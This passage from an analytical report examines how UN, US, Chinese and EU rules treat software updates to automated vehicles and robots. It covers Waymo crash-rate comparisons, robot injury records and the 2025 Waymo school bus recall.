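*UN Regulation No. 156* (2021) covers software updates in countries that use type approval. In the European Union, it has applied to all new whole-vehicle approvals since July 2024, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. The regulation governs how a manufacturer handles updates but sets no standard for how well the updated car must drive.

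A manufacturer needs a certificate for its software update management system, the procedures it uses to check, record and deliver updates. An authority examines these procedures and tests a sample vehicle to confirm that the manufacturer has implemented the documented measures. The certificate lasts up to three years, and the authority can recheck or withdraw it at any time. If the certificate expires, existing vehicle approvals remain valid. In *Software updates*, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW describes its supervision as continuous, though it relies on the manufacturer for information and cooperation.

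Software relevant to a vehicle's approval under a UN Regulation can have its own identification code, called an RXSWIN, where X is the Regulation's number. For example, Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, so the software for it would have an R157SWIN. An inspector can read the code through the car's diagnostic socket. The manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions each code covers, with checksums that reveal any alteration. The code was optional in the original Regulation, but GlobalAutoRegs reports that an amended version makes it mandatory for updates after a vehicle's registration.

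The code changes only when an update leads to an extended or new approval. If the manufacturer decides that the retrained detector doesn't affect the approval, taxis with the old and new detectors will carry the same code. The register should show the difference. But according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Questions concerning RxSWIN procedures*, Japan has asked whether authorities other than the one that granted the approval should have access to the register. Until that is settled, an inspector abroad may have to ask the manufacturer which detector a taxi was using.

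**The manufacturer's assessment.** Before issuing an update, the manufacturer must identify the systems that depend on the changed one and confirm that the update is compatible with the vehicles that will receive it. It must then assess whether the update affects an approved system, adds or alters a function, makes entries in the approval documents wrong, or means that "test results no longer cover the vehicle after modification". It records its answers, the purpose of the update, whether it sought approval, and confirmation that the update passed verification and validation tests. The manufacturer chooses these tests and sets their pass marks.

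The phrase about test results is difficult to apply to a learned component. On a strict reading, tests of the old network never cover the new one, so every retraining would go to the authority. On a loose reading, the old tests still count as long as the detector does the same job through the same interface, so hardly any retraining would go to the authority. The phrase is easier to apply to handwritten software, where an engineer can often show which test results a change doesn't affect.

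If the manufacturer concludes that a software update affects an approval, it notifies the authority that granted it. The authority can accept that the modified vehicle still complies, or ask for a further test report. It then confirms, extends or refuses the approval and informs the other countries. An extension adds the change to the existing approval, so the manufacturer doesn't have to apply for a new one. Regulation No. 156 contains this procedure for its own approvals, and other UN Regulations have similar clauses.

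Type approval was designed for vehicles still in production, which causes problems when a manufacturer wants to update cars it no longer makes. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026) describes a plan to add identifiers and update rules to 13 Regulations. Manufacturers could then obtain separate approvals for the software in registered cars and in new ones. The Netherlands objected that one vehicle type might end up with several approvals that are hard to trace. A later paper, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, suggests "live" approvals for new vehicles and "legacy" approvals for those already on the road. A taxi fleet that keeps its cars for many years would depend on legacy approvals.

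The authority that audited the update system may also not be the one that approved the car. One proposal would require a single authority to do both. According to GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers' associations object that a company with approvals from several countries would then need two or three audits of the same system. The duplication is a valid concern, but an authority that has never seen a company's procedures is poorly placed to question the company's decision that an update needed no approval.

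### What Regulation No. 185 leaves open

When UN Regulation No. 185 takes effect, the ADS will be an approved system in its own right, and changes to it will go through the steps above. The authority will be better equipped to judge those changes because it can compare them with a safety case and use in-service reports, which may reveal a faulty release. But the drafters have not settled how large a change must be before the authority has to see it. They list "System updates and thresholds" as work for the second phase, and proposals from that phase are due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

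A UN draft on AI in vehicle safety systems is stricter about retraining. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, retraining produces a new version that needs re-validation, re-verification, re-assessment and a controlled update under Regulation No. 156. This would rule out the loose reading of the old test results. Much would still depend on whether the authority or the manufacturer carries out the re-assessment.

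### Updates and recalls in the United States

An American manufacturer can send new driving software to its whole fleet without asking the federal regulator, NHTSA, for permission. Federal law deals mainly with the version being replaced. If the old software had a defect that posed an unreasonable risk to safety, the manufacturer has to recall the vehicles. European approval depends instead on whether the new version might be unsafe.

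A manufacturer must report a safety defect to NHTSA within five working days of determining that it exists. The investigation leading to that determination may take months, and a company could be tempted to delay its conclusion. NHTSA holds that the five days can start when the company should have made the determination.

The report identifies the affected vehicles and gives the estimated share that have the defect. It describes the defect, the risk and the remedy, including how the new part or software differs from the old. It also lists, in order, the events that led to the decision, such as crashes, complaints and test results. NHTSA publishes the report, and the manufacturer notifies owners within 60 days and then files quarterly figures on how many vehicles it has fixed.

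A manufacturer can carry out a recall through an over-the-air update. It must still file a report even if every car has already received the update, because the duty arises from the defect. NHTSA made this point to Tesla in 2021 after the company, without announcing a recall, sent out an update that helped its cars detect the lights of emergency vehicles.

The report is useful, even though it can look like pointless paperwork, especially for a taxi company that owns all the affected cars. It puts the cause and the dates on the public record, covers any cars that were offline when the update went out, and commits the company to a stated remedy that others can check.

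If the same kind of incident continues, NHTSA can open a recall query to examine whether the recall covered enough vehicles and whether the remedy works. The agency can demand documents and data, including those from tests of the new release. The query may end without further action, or it may lead the manufacturer to widen the recall or file another one with a better remedy. After giving the company a chance to respond, NHTSA can order a recall or a better remedy, and it can seek civil penalties if the company failed in its duties.

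The weak point in these rules is that they don't clearly separate fixing a defect from improving a product. Federal law doesn't say how many pedestrians a detector may miss. If missing 50 in 10,000 was an unreasonable risk, the retrained version is a remedy and the company must file a report with NHTSA. Otherwise, no report is required. Treating every improvement as proof of an earlier defect would make nearly every release a recall and give companies a reason to improve their software less often. But under the current rules, the company decides, at least at first, whether its own product was defective.

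**California** regulates where a driverless car operates more closely than which software release it runs. Before this year's revision of the deployment rules, a company needed the state DMV to approve an amended permit before it extended the ODD, for example to faster roads. It also had to send the DMV a copy of any federal defect report. The DMV's announcement of the revised rules doesn't mention approving individual releases, so a retrained detector used on the same streets would apparently not need a new permit.

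### Filing and approval in China

In February 2025, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and State Administration for Market Regulation told manufacturers to file over-the-air updates with the government before carrying them out. If an update changes technical parameters on which the vehicle's market permission depends, the manufacturer must first have the permission amended. Ministry guidance from 2021 also forbids manufacturers from adding or updating automated driving functions over the air without approval.

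In China, an update that fixes a defect counts as a recall, as in the United States, and the manufacturer has to file a recall plan with the market regulator. The 2025 notice forbids companies to use updates to conceal defects. A mandatory standard on software updates, GB 44496-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026 and resembles Regulation No. 156. Once China's separate standard for driving systems applies, officials can also judge updates against detailed driving requirements. That standard extends from new vehicle types to all types in July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

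### Substantial modification of a machine

For robots in the European Union, the manufacturer's assessment before sale normally remains valid until someone makes a substantial modification. Baker McKenzie (2025) explains that the new machinery law defines this term partly because technology can change after it has reached the market. The law, Regulation 2023/1230, sets several conditions, and a change has to meet all of them:

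- Someone makes the change, physically or digitally, after the machine has gone on the market or into service.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or further measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

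The last condition makes the definition narrow. Suppose a factory retrains the person detector in a robot cell, and the new version is worse at detecting people who are kneeling. The change is probably a substantial modification if the factory responds by adding a laser scanner and reprogramming the safety controller to use it, but probably not if it puts up a fence that needs no change to the controller. The most dangerous case, in which nobody notices the problem, is the least likely of the three to lead to a new assessment, because nobody will conclude that the cell needs a new safeguard.

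Whoever makes a substantial modification legally becomes the manufacturer, at least for the part of the installation that the change affects. That company has to reassess the machine, declare that it complies and, for the categories that require one, involve a notified body. A small factory could take on these duties just by retraining a detector. When a software supplier installs an update remotely, it isn't clear whether the supplier or the factory that accepted the update made the modification, so their contract should settle this in advance.

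The machinery law also requires a machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely, and to log each version of safety software uploaded after sale and keep that record for five years after the upload. Investigators could then find out which detector was running when an accident happened. Workplace law separately requires employers to keep equipment safe, whether or not a change is substantial.

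### Changes planned in advance

Under the EU AI Act's own definition, a substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan in the original conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk AI or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes to a system that keeps learning after sale are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

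The EU AI Act's rule on planned changes has little direct effect on self-driving vehicles and industrial robots. The Act leaves the requirements for road vehicles to vehicle law, and it now treats machinery similarly. Its high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as recruitment tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that the Act still covers directly. It is unclear whether the Commission will copy the rule on planned changes when it adds equivalent requirements to the machinery law. That law's definition of "substantial modification" already excludes changes that the manufacturer planned, but it doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be.

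American medical device law has much more developed rules for planned changes. A manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer lists the intended changes, describes how it will develop and test each one, sets the criteria for passing the tests, and assesses the risks. A change that follows the plan needs no new application.

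A plan for the pedestrian detector might allow retraining as long as the cameras, the interface and the ODD stay the same. The new version would have to pass an agreed set of tests, with separate limits on misses for children, wheelchair users and people lying in the road. If it exceeded any limit, the company would need approval. A plan that promised only "periodic retraining to improve performance" would cover almost anything, so an authority should reject it.

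### The retrained detector under each set of rules

The table follows the detector through each system, with the same kind of network guarding a robot cell in the last two rows.

| Rules | Who decides first | Likely treatment of the new detector |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulations 156 and, once in force, 185 | Manufacturer, under an audited procedure | An extension on the strict reading, an internal record on the loose one |
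| US federal law | Manufacturer | No approval, but a recall if the old detector was defective |
| California | Manufacturer | Apparently no new permit while the ODD is unchanged |
| China | Manufacturer files, ministry can refuse | Probably approval before release, because it updates an automated driving function |
| EU machinery law | Whoever makes the change | No new assessment unless all the conditions for a substantial modification are met |
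| EU AI Act | Provider | No direct effect, with equivalent rules for machinery due by August 2028 |

Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 test pedestrians used wheelchairs, and that the old detector missed one of them and the new one missed four. The new detector would be better on average but possibly much worse for wheelchair users. A manufacturer that looked only at the overall result could, in good faith, classify the update as harmless under every set of rules in the table. Under almost all of them, the better average would also help the manufacturer argue that existing approvals still hold and that an unchanged robot cell has become safer.

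### Judging a change before knowing its effects

The legal criteria depend on how a change affects safety, which for a retrained network is unknown until it has been tested. A careful manufacturer will therefore test an update before classifying it. This helps only if the tests include the people or situations that the new version handles worse. Classifying an update as minor also tends to reduce the number of people who look for such cases.

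UN guidance hasn't resolved this. UNECE advises against significantly modifying certified functions without renewed certification, but this may not apply to a retrained detector, which performs the same function as before but makes different mistakes. Governments also disagreed about the status of the document that contains this advice. It was a draft resolution in November 2023 and was presented again in 2024 only as guidance, to reflect its level of maturity. Canada and the European Commission saw no need to endorse even the guidance, but the World Forum adopted it in June 2024.

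The UN has since set up an informal working group on AI, which is compiling a catalogue of risks. At the group's March 2026 meeting, members asked for the catalogue to cover the effects of software updates (GlobalAutoRegs). By April the catalogue listed 23 risks, including insufficient test coverage, and Britain proposed adding ineffective management of changes to AI. In its April draft, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the group acknowledges that existing rules may need evaluation to deal with testing and updating AI. In June the group asked for another year, and its formal document is now due in June 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). It will be a reference document, so binding rules on retraining would take longer.

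The classification could depend on test results instead of the manufacturer's opinion. For example, a rule might require the company to notify the authority if the new detector misses two or more of 100 wheelchair users. If the true miss rate is still 1%, chance alone would trigger the rule 26% of the time. If the rate has doubled to 2%, the rule would fail to trigger 40% of the time. A test this small would send many harmless updates to the authority and let many harmful ones through.

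With 1,000 wheelchair users and a threshold of 15 misses, the two error rates drop to about 8% and 10%, which is low enough to be useful, and a large developer could collect the images. The rule would still need such a test for every group and situation that matters, and some of those tests would raise false alarms by chance. An authority could ask for a second, larger sample whenever a test raises an alarm, which would take less work than reviewing the whole release. The scheme would not cover situations that nobody has listed.

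### Prior approval or fast fixes

The main argument for prior approval is that the company classifying an update usually wants to release it. Prior approval lets people outside the company ask, before the release, how the update affects cyclists, wheelchair users and others whose risks don't show up in an average.

But an authority can take too long to review a release. If a developer issued a release every six weeks and each review took eight, the next release would be ready before the authority had finished with the last. Developers would combine many changes into a few large releases, which are harder to review, and vehicles would keep running with known faults in the meantime. The authority might not find much either, since it would mostly be reading results from the manufacturer's own tests. The Dutch proposal to audit how companies manage AI, instead of re-approving model updates, is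 meant to avoid such delays.

A single rule for all updates is therefore a poor choice. A company should be free to narrow the ODD at once, for example by keeping its taxis off roads where the detector has failed, as long as it tells the authority the same day. It should need approval before adding new kinds of road, because waiting is somewhat inconvenient but rarely leaves a known danger in place. Retraining within the same ODD could follow a plan agreed beforehand. The company would send the authority the results for each group of road users before release, so that the authority could object without having to approve every version. The company could release an urgent fix before sending these results only if no restriction would contain the fault, and it would have to send the full results soon afterwards.

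Any such scheme will let some bad releases through, and the present rules barely cover what should happen next. Regulation No. 156 requires that a car can return to its previous software, or enter a safe state, if an over-the-air update fails or is interrupted. It has no equivalent requirement for an update that installs correctly but makes the car drive badly. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed in October 2026 that manufacturers have an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures. A useful plan would have to name who can halt the fleet, state which earlier release is safe to restore, and provide for passengers whose cars have stopped.

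The Commission also wants explicit links from findings in service to corrective action and a review of the approval. If reports showed that the retrained detector was missing wheelchair users, the manufacturer would have to correct it, and the authority would have to reconsider whether the approval was still justified. The authority could also use such findings in later decisions. If an update classified as minor had caused injuries, it could examine how the company reached that classification and demand to see more of its updates in future. The proposals are candidates for the second phase of amendments, so the first vehicles approved under Regulation No. 185 will probably go into service without these rules.

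## Crash and injury records from vehicles and robots in service

Crash records document actual harm, with whatever software the vehicle was running at the time. In the United States, most public data on driverless car crashes come from one federal order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028.

### The US crash reporting order

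The order applies only to the companies it names, which numbered 106 in May 2026. They must report a crash on a public road if the ADS was engaged during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. The report is due within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Other crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, a company must report a crash only if its vehicle was the only one involved or struck something. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 a day.

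Earlier versions of the order required companies to report almost any contact. If another car nudged a self-driving taxi waiting at a red light, the company had to report it, but now it usually doesn't have to. A drop in reports after June 2025 is therefore not evidence of better driving. The order also defines a crash as a physical impact, so a company doesn't have to file a crash report when its taxi drives past a stopped school bus without touching anything.

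NHTSA received fourteen comments on the order this year and kept it unchanged. It declined to require reports of mileage or near misses because the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. Auto Innovators, the carmakers' association, also says the data are unfit for statistical comparison. The reports alone are unfit for this because 50 crashes could be a good record or a terrible one, depending on the distance driven. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. Other companies publish little or none, so outsiders cannot calculate comparable crash rates for their vehicles.

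### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's *Safety Impact* covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts every crash involving contact with a taxi, regardless of fault, including when the taxi had stopped in the road but not when it was parked in a valid space.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
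|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower | 85% to 99% |

The intervals in the table are calculated from the crash counts (about 183, 80 and 3) and treat the human benchmark as exact. The benchmark is itself an estimate, so the real uncertainty is larger. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles to detect a difference, as the 3/n rule would suggest.

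The reduction varies widely by crash type. Human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For crashes that injured pedestrians, the figures are 93 and 7. The reduction is smallest for front-to-rear crashes that caused injuries, at 169 for human drivers and 88 for Waymo. Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in most of them another driver probably ran into the taxi.

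Two earlier peer-reviewed papers by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo used similar methods. The first, in 2024, covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. The second covered 56.7 million miles and, according to Waymo, found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

### How the human benchmark works

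Waymo bases its benchmark on police crash records and estimates of total mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties. It leaves out freeways, so the results don't measure how safely its cars drive there. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes per mile. It can't adjust for the time of day, since the mileage data are annual averages.

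Crash records for human drivers are also less complete than Waymo's. Waymo's cars detect and report very slight contacts. In 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour. People often settle such collisions without calling the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo multiplies the police count by about 1.47 (1 divided by 0.68). It doesn't adjust the counts of airbag or serious-injury crashes for underreporting, which probably makes Waymo look slightly worse in those comparisons.

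### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, used a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion.

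Driverless Waymo vehicles had 64 comparable crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, while human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles in the same urban areas. Both rates exclude freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, with an interval of 68% to 89%.

Those results depend on the researchers' judgment. They were confident about only 25 of the 64 crashes and marked the other 39 "maybe". Without those 39, Waymo's rate would be 88% lower than the human one. The difference would disappear only if they were wrong about 139 of the 308 driverless Waymo incidents that they considered too minor to report. That seems very unlikely, although the descriptions were often vague and nearly all contained redactions.

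There were too few of the rarer crashes to draw firm conclusions about them. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above that of human drivers, but the interval runs from 62% below the human rate to almost four times as high. Waymo's later data are much more informative, with nine crashes that injured cyclists against 65 expected.

The two benchmarks for injury crashes agree closely in two cities but not in the third.

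| Area | IIHS, human injury crashes per million miles | After correction for under-reporting | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

The San Francisco figures probably differ mainly because of geography. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gave more weight to the dense streets where its taxis mostly drive. Waymo's approach is more relevant to its own service, but it changes the result substantially. Waymo's injury-crash rate in San Francisco is 90% below its own benchmark and would be 64% below the corrected IIHS figure. The rate is clearly lower than the human rate against either benchmark, but the exact percentage is less certain than the narrow intervals suggest.

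Insurance claims data doesn't depend on whether someone reported a crash to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. Property-damage claims were 88% less frequent than for human drivers, and bodily-injury claims were 92% less frequent. Compared with people driving the newest cars, which have better safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Little of Waymo's advantage therefore comes from comparing new taxis with older cars.

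### Objections to the comparisons

Streetsblog USA (2026), reporting on the IIHS study, called its human standard far too low. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that the standard includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo replies that the comparison measures its effect on roads as they are now, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. This is a fair defence of the method, but it does not answer the objection, because the UN rules require an ADS to match a competent and careful driver, and a fleet could beat the average driver without doing so. Only simulations, such as Waymo's reconstructed crashes, have compared its cars directly with an attentive driver.

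Empty cars also lower the injury figures, because nobody inside can get hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes involved an empty taxi. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes above a set level of severity across all the companies that report. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the first figure to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo points out that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off an airbag are down by as much as injury crashes. This is a strong reply, because it shows that Waymo's cars also have fewer hard collisions.

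Driverless taxis may also add traffic. Waymo argues that total mileage would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel out the safety benefit, but that threshold depends on what the rides replace. A taxi with 18% of the human injury-crash rate could drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile it replaced and still cause fewer injury crashes. If the passenger would otherwise have taken a train, almost every taxi mile adds some risk.

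Another problem is that the companies write the crash descriptions themselves. Jang used a language model to classify the descriptions and checked the results against the reported points of contact. In 26 crashes, the contact points showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way because it tended to follow the company's account. Human readers may be less easily misled, but the IIHS researchers relied on the same kind of descriptions, whereas counts of airbag deployments don't depend on them.

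Jang therefore used the contact data for his main result on rear-end crashes. Automated cars struck the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times they were struck from behind, while for human drivers the two are equally common. This looks very good for the automated cars, but they could also produce such a ratio by braking suddenly and causing more drivers to run into them. Jang found no sign of this in how the cars were moving at impact.

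### Which release drove the miles

All these figures combine many software releases, and apparently no published study reports results for each release separately. Waymo explains that splitting the miles into smaller groups makes the results less certain, and that researchers studying automatic braking also combine systems from several manufacturers. The company relies on its safety case and tests to judge each new release.

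The IIHS table of crashes by year is the closest thing to a breakdown by software release, though each year included several releases. Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but chance could explain the drop. The mix of cities also changed, with Phoenix's share of the miles falling from 71% to 52%.

A running total changes slowly when a new release is worse. Waymo's fleet drove about 51 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, or 19% of its total, based on the difference between the current figures and those to March. If its injury-crash rate had doubled in that quarter, the overall reduction would have been 79% instead of 82%. Waymo (2026) says that its results held up even though its operating environment changed substantially between updates. That is reassuring about the service as a whole, but it doesn't rule out a fairly bad quarter.

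Combining releases can also hide a problem in one situation. In this invented example, a company replaces release A with release B.

| | Dry miles | Crashes in the dry | Miles in rain | Crashes in rain | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release A | 18 million | 18 | 2 million | 2 | 1.00 |
| Release B | 27 million | 12 | 3 million | 9 | 0.70 |
| Both | 45 million | 30 | 5 million | 11 | 0.82 |

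The company's published overall crash rate falls from 1.00 with release A to 0.82 with release B, but release B's crash rate in rain is three times release A's. Someone deciding whether to run the taxis in a storm needs release B's rate in rain, which the overall figure doesn't show.

Waymo's point about small numbers is only partly convincing now that its fleet is so large. A release that drives 23 million miles in six weeks would have about 16 injury crashes at Waymo's average rate, and about 32 if it were twice as dangerous. If Waymo flagged any release that reached 24, it would detect the doubling about 90% of the time and wrongly flag a release with the average rate about 3% of the time. Waymo could therefore publish a useful overall figure for each release.

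The argument is much stronger for individual situations. At the average rate, the same release would be expected to have 0.8 crashes that injured cyclists, or 2.3 if it were three times as dangerous to them. The dangerous release would have two or more such crashes 67% of the time, but an unchanged one would too 18% of the time. For problems like this, targeted tests and reviews of individual incidents will remain more useful than crash rates.

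Outsiders can't do the calculation themselves. NHTSA added separate fields for hardware and software versions in 2023, according to its *SGO 2021 01 Data Element Definitions*. But its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* lets a company request confidentiality for three items: the name of the system version, whether the car was within its ODD, and the description of the crash. Consumer Reports (2026) was among the organisations that raised concerns about public access to the reports. NHTSA replied that federal law requires it to protect confidential business information. Even if the version were public, researchers would still need to know how many miles each release had driven.

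### Near misses as an early signal

Regulators would like a measure that reacts sooner than crash counts. The European Commission tested two candidates using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs.

Distance headway is the gap to the vehicle ahead. Time to collision is that gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of four seconds. If both cars travel at the same speed, the time to collision is infinite, even when they are only three metres apart on a motorway. Distance headway would show that this gap is dangerously small.

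Using either measure as an alarm requires a threshold. A more sensitive threshold catches more crashes but also flags more normal driving. Plotting the share of crashes caught against the share of normal driving flagged, for every possible threshold, gives a curve. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect measure and 0.5 for one that does no better than chance. It was 0.883 for distance headway and 0.832 for time to collision. If each measure's values follow bell curves of equal width in crashes and in normal driving, a distance headway threshold that catches 80% of crashes would also flag 20% of normal driving. A time to collision threshold that catches about 75% of crashes would flag about 25% of normal driving.

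Such an alarm would be almost useless for picking out individual crashes. Among 100,000 stretches of driving, only one of which included a crash, it would flag about 20,000 normal ones. The measures are more useful for spotting trends, since a fleet that suddenly starts following other cars more closely deserves attention.

The crashes and near-crashes came from SHRP 2, an American study that recorded people's everyday driving. A short gap is dangerous for people partly because they look away and react slowly, so an automated car, which may react faster, could be safe at the same gap. Its logs would also omit anything it never detected, which is a problem with counts of hard braking too. The scores therefore don't show that either measure would predict crashes by driverless cars, or that a release with fewer near misses would have fewer crashes.

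Checking that would require indicator readings and crash counts from many releases of the same driving system. The Commission plans to use more datasets and collect data on the road. Companies such as Waymo probably already have much of this data, but American regulators will not receive it routinely because NHTSA decided not to collect reports of near misses.

### Deaths and injuries involving robots

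Records for robots are much sparser. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths involving robots over 26 years in the national census of workplace deaths. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of the deaths. In 78%, the robot struck the worker while moving under its own power, often during maintenance.

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identified 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in the severe injury reports that employers sent to OSHA.

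| Type of robot | Accidents | Injuries | Most common injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 54 | 66 | Finger amputations, fractures of the head and torso |
| Mobile | 23 | 27 | Fractures of the legs and feet |

Workers clearing a jam or making an adjustment are often inside the guards that normally protect them, where a robot arm that starts moving can strike them or trap them against a fixture. Locking off the power before entering would prevent many of these accidents, whatever software the robot uses.

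Both studies probably missed cases. They depend on someone having mentioned a robot in a short written account, and OSHA's injury data leave out states that run their own workplace safety programmes, including Michigan, Indiana, Kentucky and Tennessee, which have many car factories and therefore many robots. Without public figures for robots' running hours, researchers can't turn the counts into rates or compare robots with the machines and manual work they replaced.

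The records also don't systematically identify learned components or software versions. When an arm is recorded as having "moved unexpectedly", the cause could be a learned model, a handwritten program, a faulty switch or a colleague who pressed start. Most of the deaths happened before learned components were common in factories. The low totals therefore don't show whether learned components are safe or dangerous.

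This makes a bad release hard to find. Suppose a supplier retrains a person detector and installs it in 100 factories, and two workers in different states lose fingers in the following month. The federal data would show two accidents with stationary robots and nothing to connect them. The supplier might notice if both factories complained, but each factory might blame its own worker or integrator. If injury reports included the robot's model and the version of its safety software, an investigator could at least see that both factories had been running the same release.

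## The Waymo school bus recall, from faulty release to second investigation

Federal filings connect one series of incidents to a specific release of Waymo's software and to a cause. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses, and the company installed a fix within about two months. A year later NHTSA opened a second investigation because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix.

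### A new prediction method and an old courtesy

According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the driving software had a feature for keeping out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. If the software classified the car as blocking one, the car moved on. The feature had existed for some time without causing this problem.

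The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side, was extended.

This resembles the earlier example of a planner tuned to an old detector's mistakes. Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that a bus loading children won't move until it closes its door and turns off its signals, so a car has no reason to clear its path. The remedy reverses the priority, so staying still for the bus now comes before getting out of its way.

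### From the first event to the recall

Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September. On 22 September one of its cars slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on too early. The company's monitoring detected the incident, and engineers later identified it as the first known case of the defect.

On the same day, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and down its other side past the stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo said the bus was blocking the driveway the car was leaving and that the lights and stop sign were not visible, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. If the lights were hidden, the incident was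 close to the hidden-lights scenario that can defeat a safety case, and the recall's explanation may not cover it. The recall report doesn't name the city of its first event, so that event and the Atlanta incident may be separate.

NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from the media and opened an investigation, PE25013, on 17 October. Waymo's fleet was then driving about 2 million miles a week, and the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

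Waymo's engineers found the cause that month while examining a rise in how often its cars passed school buses. On 30 October a company committee decided to issue a fix outside the normal release schedule. Waymo validated the fix and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event.

On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it planned to file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's Safety Board decided to do so on 2 December, after reviewing how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. The company filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the software fix.

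### What Austin's cameras recorded

The fullest independent record comes from the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) in Texas, which has cameras on all 519 buses. The cameras record a passing car whether or not the car recognised the bus. The district found the violations when it reviewed its footage after the Atlanta incident, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

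Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, counts 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five of the 19 happened after Waymo told the district about its software updates in a letter of 5 November. The district concluded that the updates were not working.

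That conclusion was premature, because all five cars may still have been running the old release. Installation began only on 5 November and finished on 17 November, three days after the last of the 19 violations. Waymo could have avoided the misunderstanding by telling the district when the last car would be updated.

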